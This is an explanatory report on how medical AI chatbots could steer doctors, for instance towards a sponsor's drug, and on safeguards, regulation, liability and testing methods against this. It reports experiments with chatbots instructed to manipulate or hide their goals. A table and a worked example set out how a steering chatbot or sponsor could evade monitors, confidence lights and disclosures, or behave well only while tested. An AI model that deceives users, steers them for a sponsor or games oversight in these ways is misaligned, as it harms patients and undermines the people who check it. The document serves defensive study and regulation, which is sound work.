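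A fuller disclosure about halved a chatbot's influence in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had the chatbot argue for a government policy and measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. Attitudes moved 12.6 points towards the policy with no disclosure and 13.1 points when a label identified the chatbot as AI. They moved only 6.3 points when people also read which view the chatbot was meant to promote and the instructions it had received, including an instruction to hide its goal. The label gave people no new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

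The experiments also differ in what people had to decide, so the detail of the disclosure may not be the only reason the results differ. A reader has little reason to refuse a sponsored book that looks as good as the others, and a doctor choosing between two acceptable drugs may have just as little reason to refuse the sponsored one.

Even the fuller disclosure removed only about half of the chatbot's influence, and it could reduce the influence of good advice too. In the policy experiment, people who read the disclosure rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties. A company might therefore lose influence by reporting its aim honestly and keep it by lying, unless someone checks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that the notice's effect may fade as people get used to it, and a doctor could see it dozens of times a day.

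Neither experiment found that disclosing an interest made people follow the advice more. But transparency about the evidence behind an answer can have that effect. When physicians using the dermatology assistant CORA thought that a citation supported its answer, they were much more likely to accept it, as Chanda and colleagues found:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
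| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 34% | 77% |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 92% | 35% |

The physicians judged whether the citation supported the answer, so some may have seen support because CORA had already convinced them. Still, references seem a poor safeguard if doctors treat their presence as proof. A sponsor could disclose its interest and then add real but selective references that restore the doctor's confidence.

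### Warnings during the conversation

A separate program can monitor the conversation and warn users when the chatbot appears to be steering them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. The chatbot followed a script of manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand, but worded them to fit the conversation.

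Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either figure. Briefing people about the tactics in advance did not significantly reduce how often they followed the recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite other research in which three methods of making people stop and think failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people's decisions about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

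About 80% of participants did not flag a single manipulative reply, even though the warnings changed what some of them did. A hospital therefore could not judge such a tool by counting complaints. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes another interface that exposes manipulative tactics, and evaluates it by measuring changes in belief. For doctors, it would be useful to measure these changes as well as count decisions.

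A program that looks for recognisable manipulation tactics could easily miss what a reply leaves out, such as the risk of bleeding from a blood thinner. To catch such omissions, the program would also need to check replies against the medical evidence.

### A confidence signal is also advice

A doctor who rejects a recommendation because its light is red may be following the light without thinking harder about the patient. If so, whoever controls the light can steer her decisions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that faulty monitoring programs can turn people away from accurate information.

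A sponsor that controlled only one of the three models could still change the color of the traffic light from the Pakistani trial. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and, without interference, all three models rate a recommendation for the sponsor's drug at 86%. The light is red. If the sponsor makes one model answer 100% instead, the average rises to 90.7% and the light turns orange. The sponsor could also make a competitor's drug look worse. A recommendation gets a green light only if all three models rate it at 100%, so a single rating of 99% turns the light orange.

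A light that shows accurate ratings may also fail to detect steering. If two drugs are equally acceptable, the models can correctly give a high rating to every recommendation for the sponsor's drug.

### Would any of this stop a chatbot that argues back?

| Safeguard | Tested on clinicians? | Tested against deliberate steering? | How a steering chatbot might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Yes | No | Promote an acceptable option |
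| General warning about errors | No | No | Give good advice in most cases and steer in a few |
| Deciding first | Yes | No | Find out the doctor's answer and argue against it |
| Heat map | Yes | No | Show a heat map made to fit the advice |
| Disclosure of aim and instructions | No | Yes | Depend on a company that misreports them |
| Warnings during the conversation | No | Yes | Leave out facts instead of using familiar tactics |

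The tests on clinicians used ordinary software errors or errors researchers had planted, and the wrong answers did not serve a common aim. The tests of safeguards against deliberate steering used members of the public who were choosing books, forming opinions on policy or doing everyday tasks. Nobody seems to have tested a safeguard on doctors talking with a chatbot instructed to mislead them.

Results from fixed advice may not carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot can respond to the safeguard itself. If a doctor mentions that the rating models put a red light beside its recommendation, the chatbot can reply that the rating did not account for her patient's weak kidneys. The reply may be true, but she would have to work out for herself whether it justifies ignoring the light.

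## How should medical AI be tested and supervised for this risk?

Much regulation of medical software assumes that a doctor will catch the software's mistakes if she can see why it recommends a drug and is free to reject it. The physicians in the neurocritical care experiment were free to reject the chatbot's advice, but most still made harmful decisions when it had instructions to mislead them. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), a commentary for clinicians, also doubts that a doctor's review is a reliable safeguard, but recent US policy depends on that review.

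### What the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some advice software counts as a device. Under a 2016 law, software is exempt if it meets four criteria. The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. To be exempt, software must:

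- not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings;
- work from medical information such as patient records, guidelines and published studies;
- support a health professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it;
- let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Applied to the advice about the man with pneumonia, the criteria would probably give these results:

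| Advice | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Outline of a patch on the X-ray | Device, because the software analyses an image |
| Sepsis score | Device, because an urgent decision leaves little time for review |
| Warning about levofloxacin and warfarin | Exempt if the doctor can review its basis |
| Ranked list of antibiotics | Exempt if the decision is not urgent and the doctor can review its basis |
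| A single recommended antibiotic | Depends on whether other drugs would also be suitable |

Software that gives only one recommendation normally fails the third criterion. But since January, the FDA has said it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic. The National Law Review pointed out that the January guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether only one option is appropriate. This matters for steering because a sponsor would like its drug to appear as the only choice.

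The FDA's description of automation bias includes both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. The agency used to consider this bias when deciding whether software supported or directed a doctor. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that the FDA removed its discussion of the bias in 2026, which widened the exemption for such software. The agency now considers automation and time pressure under the fourth criterion for exemption, reasoning that a doctor in a hurry cannot weigh other information.

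But doctors with time to check also follow wrong advice. Physicians using the dermatology assistant CORA often gave up correct answers even though they could read its sources. To meet the fourth criterion, a developer should describe the software's purpose, inputs, methods and validation in plain language. The FDA adds only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases.

An alert like Practice Fusion's might still be exempt. The FDA's examples of exempt software include prompts for a pain assessment before a patient goes home, and lists of treatment options. But the agency expects the underlying medical information to be complete, so an alert that ignored the main guideline on opioids could fail to qualify. The guidance does not cover labelling requirements for decision support that a drug company distributes or pays others to distribute. Kickback law would still apply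 to a secret payment.

The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate chatbots. According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the agency asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains that the approach in the discussion paper would rate a tool by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that acts under a professional's supervision would rank as less risky than an autonomous one, so the doctor would again count as a safeguard.

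*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. The law firm Covington expects a final policy to take longer, perhaps several years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which chatbots count as devices.

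### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. The law firm Wiggin notes that the ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

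The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. On that reading, the ban could cover a chatbot that learned deceptive tactics in training, but probably not one that quietly favoured the more profitable of two equally good drugs, because significant harm to patients would be hard to show.

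According to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*, this ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide annual turnover. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 did not postpone the ban.

The amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers will have to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, detect malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias.

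Awareness is a weak requirement. AI training did not prevent errors in the Pakistani trial, and general warnings have had mixed results.

Developers could meet the requirements of the FDA's exemption and these two EU articles on paper without testing their software with doctors. None of these rules requires them to measure how often doctors follow wrong advice, whether the errors favour a particular product, or whether the influence persists after the software is removed.

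### Could fear of lawsuits make doctors comply?

Doctors are free to reject software's advice, but doing so may be legally risky. Bettelheim (2026) described a series of mock-jury experiments in a November Axios article, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one against a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain and one against a radiologist who missed a chest abnormality that was lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI.

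| What participants read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |

2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for lung cancer and for error rates. The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance, so an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist gave no clear protection unless participants learned its error rate. Participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when the AI found the abnormality, though this penalty also shrank when they learned how unreliable the AI was. According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*,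 a blog post from AZmed, which sells such software, support for the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49% when participants read that half of the AI's alarms were false.

When an AI flags bleeding on a scan and the radiologist sees none, the safer choice for her is to order another scan. If it finds nothing, the patient loses some time and money, but if she trusts her own judgement and is wrong, she is more likely to lose a lawsuit than she would have been without the AI.

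A rough calculation shows how large this pressure could be. Suppose she normally orders another scan when she thinks the chance of bleeding is above 20%, which implies that she considers a false alarm a quarter as bad as a missed bleed. If her only concern is losing a lawsuit, the AI's alarm makes a missed bleed about 1.3 times as bad for her as before (73% divided by 56%). A false alarm is then only 0.19 times as bad as a missed bleed, so her threshold falls from 20% to 16%, in addition to any change in her estimate of the risk. A company that profited from follow-up scans could exploit this pressure by making its software raise more alarms.

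The participants were jurors, not radiologists, so the study does not show that doctors respond this way. They also read much less than a real jury would hear, and did not deliberate over real evidence. The cases did not involve a doctor choosing between drugs. Still, Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told Bettelheim that he was concerned about an increase in "defensive medicine", meaning tests that doctors order mainly to protect themselves.

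Several proposals aim to reduce the pressure. In a later experiment with 282 participants, described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's team found that double-checking the AI's results could make jurors less likely to blame the radiologist, but double-checking takes time. The American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors from liability when AI harms patients and require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose performance data. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare providers have also asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

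Brian Sheppard, a law professor, told AJMC (2026) that he suspects software companies will be better able to shield themselves. Protecting only doctors who followed the AI could backfire by giving doctors another reason not to disagree with it. A better rule would protect a doctor who recorded a sensible reason for her decision, whether or not she followed the advice.

### Step 1: Give doctors slanted advice before release

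Developers usually test whether software gives right answers, but they also need to test what doctors do when the answers are wrong. Before a treatment chatbot goes on sale, independent researchers could randomly assign doctors to use the normal product, a version secretly instructed to promote a particular drug, or no chatbot. All the doctors would work on the same written cases with their usual reference sources. The slanted version should be able to argue back when doctors disagree, and some cases should include ordinary errors and omissions that don't favour any product.

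A trial needs a group of doctors working without a chatbot to measure the harm from bad advice. The trials in Pakistan and in neurocritical care had no such group. Testing doctors with a slanted version of the product measures how far they would follow it if someone corrupted it. Finding out whether the product is already slanted requires a separate audit of its recommendations.

The cost depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. The following estimates assume that without slanted advice, half the doctors choose the drug, that each doctor handles 20 cases at 11 minutes per case, and that doctors' time costs $200 an hour. They also assume a modest correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same doctor.

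| Effect to detect | Doctors in three groups | Cost of doctors' time |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 60% | 114 | about $84,000 |
| From 50% to 53% | 1,275 | about $935,000 |

The smaller trial would probably detect a chatbot as persuasive as the one in the neurocritical care experiment, but not a slant as weak as the paid opioid alert's.

The trial has to deceive doctors who will go back to treating real patients, so researchers should correct every false claim at the end and check a few weeks later that no false beliefs remain. They could use invented drugs instead, but doctors who know nothing about a drug may be unusually easy to persuade. A trial may also overstate the risk, because doctors have little reason to resist a sponsor's drug when no patient will take it. It may understate the risk if it includes so many errors that doctors become suspicious. A poor result is therefore a reason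 to redesign the product and test it again, but it doesn't prove that the product would harm patients.

### Step 2: Log the advice that some doctors do not see

Once the software is in use, a hospital can run it for every patient but show its advice only to randomly chosen doctors. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment, and they note that the researchers can still record what the software would have recommended. The difference in how often doctors choose the recommended option when they can and cannot see it is the pull of the advice:

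Pull = share choosing the recommended option when it is visible − share choosing it when it is hidden

Researchers should measure the software's influence on doctors' decisions separately for right advice, wrong advice and advice that favours a sponsor's product. The Spanish study of simulated consultations made the same comparison.

One method in the FDA's discussion paper is "shadow deployment", which runs software on real patients without letting it affect their care. This can reveal errors in the advice, but it cannot show how doctors would respond to the advice unless some of them see it. Chatbots are harder to test this way because they give no advice until someone asks a question. A hospital could generate a standard question from each patient's record, but doctors might have asked something else.

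Running the software twice as widely as necessary costs relatively little. Expert review costs more because experts have to decide which recommendations were right. Reviewing only a random sample would reduce that cost.

The log may contain a correct warning that nobody saw, which is a serious ethical problem. If the software detects a brain bleed and the hospital hides the result, the patient could die because of the study. Hospitals should therefore never hide types of urgent warnings that have already proved useful, and an independent committee should be able to stop the study. The log could also become evidence in court, and the mock-jury results suggest that jurors might judge a hospital harshly if its AI had found the problem.

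The comparison can also produce false alarms. If a doctor follows the first recommendation and orders a test, the result enters the record and changes the software's later advice, so the two groups of patients no longer receive comparable recommendations. Researchers can avoid this by counting only the first recommendation for each patient. Conversations between doctors make the advice look less influential than it is, because they spread it to the group that should not see it.

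### Step 3: Take the tool away from some doctors

A withdrawal test can show whether the tool's influence persists after doctors stop using it, but the test needs a comparison group of doctors who have never used the tool. Such doctors will be hard to find if everyone gets access on the first day. The hospital should therefore give doctors access gradually, in random order, and begin the withdrawal periods before the last doctors get the tool.

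Temporarily turning off an AI tool harms patients much more with some tools than with others. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so turning off such a tool for 10,000 women could leave about 14 cancers undetected at that screening. No hospital should do this to check for deskilling when it could ask radiologists to read old mammograms without AI. Withdrawing a chatbot that helps doctors choose between two similar blood thinners for two weeks would do much less harm, because doctors could consult a guideline instead.

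Doctors who suddenly lose a familiar tool may be slow or irritable for a few days, which could look like lost skill. Excluding those days would avoid this error but miss any influence that faded quickly, so researchers should report results both with and without them. Repeat prescriptions can also cause a false alarm, so the test should count new prescriptions separately.

### Step 4: Check for drift towards products

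Product drift is a gradual shift in recommendations or orders towards a particular product. An audit should track both recommendations and orders, because neither is enough by itself.

| Recommendations for the product | Orders for the product | What might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Steering, or a good reason such as a new trial or a lower price |
| Rise | No change | Doctors reject the advice or do not see it |
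| No change | Rise | Adverts beside the answers, sales visits, carry-over from earlier advice or a new guideline |
| No change | No change | No new slant, though the advice may have been slanted from the start |

Auditors need a fixed standard. They could submit the same set of invented patients to the software every month and compare its choices with guidelines and with other models. The set should include cases in which several drugs are acceptable, because a sponsor can gain most from those without the software making an obvious error. Auditors should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, so that a company can't make its software behave well only during the test.

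Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the current version of a model with its earlier versions and with models from other companies. Clinicians would then investigate the recommendations on which they disagree. Nobody has validated this method in hospitals or worked out its cost. It could fail if every model was trained on the same one-sided research.

Auditors also need to compare orders with those of doctors who don't use the software. Long-acting opioid claims fell among Practice Fusion users even after the paid alert was introduced, so an auditor looking for a rise would have found nothing wrong. The effect was visible only in comparison with other doctors, whose prescribing had fallen further.

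Automatic tests are cheap, so the main expense is obtaining and linking the records. Privacy rules can make it hard to compare patients across hospitals, according to Abtahi and colleagues. A hospital could also misuse the data to pressure doctors who prescribe expensive drugs. Giving an outside auditor monthly totals instead of individual records could limit both problems, but totals would hide a slant that affected only a small group of patients.

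False alarms are almost certain because the audit makes many comparisons. If auditors check 50 products a month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect 2.5 false alarms a month, or 30 a year. They can reduce this to 1.5 a year by repeating each suspicious result on new cases and acting only if both tests agree. But requiring both tests to agree makes real slants harder to catch. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a slant, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

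Even a confirmed shift may have an innocent explanation. For example, a hospital may have changed its list of preferred drugs to save money, and the FDA treats software that recommends drugs from such lists as ordinary decision support. Auditors should therefore review the hospital's purchasing decisions and the vendor's contracts with drug companies before they accuse anyone. The contracts can also reveal commercial influence, as Practice Fusion's contract would have done for its alert.

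### Is more testing worth the delay?

The case against heavy testing is strongest for tools that already help patients. If a programme screens 500,000 women a year and an AI tool finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, delaying the tool by a year means 700 cancers are missed in that year's screening. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. Large companies can afford long trials more easily than small companies can. A chatbot may also change so often that doctors are using a new version by the time the trial results arrive.

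The case for more testing is that doctors and patients are unlikely to notice a slant in software advice by themselves. Hardly any physicians in the neurocritical care experiment suspected they were being steered, and it took a criminal investigation to uncover the history of the opioid alert. If a chatbot reaches hundreds of thousands of doctors, even a small slant can affect many patients before anyone notices.

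These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the steps take different amounts of time. In the smaller version of the trial in step 1, each doctor would spend less than four hours on the cases. This trial need not delay a product for long, and a developer could repeat it after a major change. The other three steps happen while the software is in use. Long pre-release trials that follow patients' health make more sense for tools that could cause severe harm. The FDA also seems to favour flexibility. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency does not suggest a prospective trial for every device.

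The agency has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Lenz observes that it has been reluctant to do this in practice, and that some of the monitoring might require new legal powers. Exempt software is another gap. A hospital can demand test results before it buys a tool, but it has no such power over a free chatbot that doctors use on their own phones. Earlier release is reasonable only if a regulator can require the later tests and withdraw a product that fails them.
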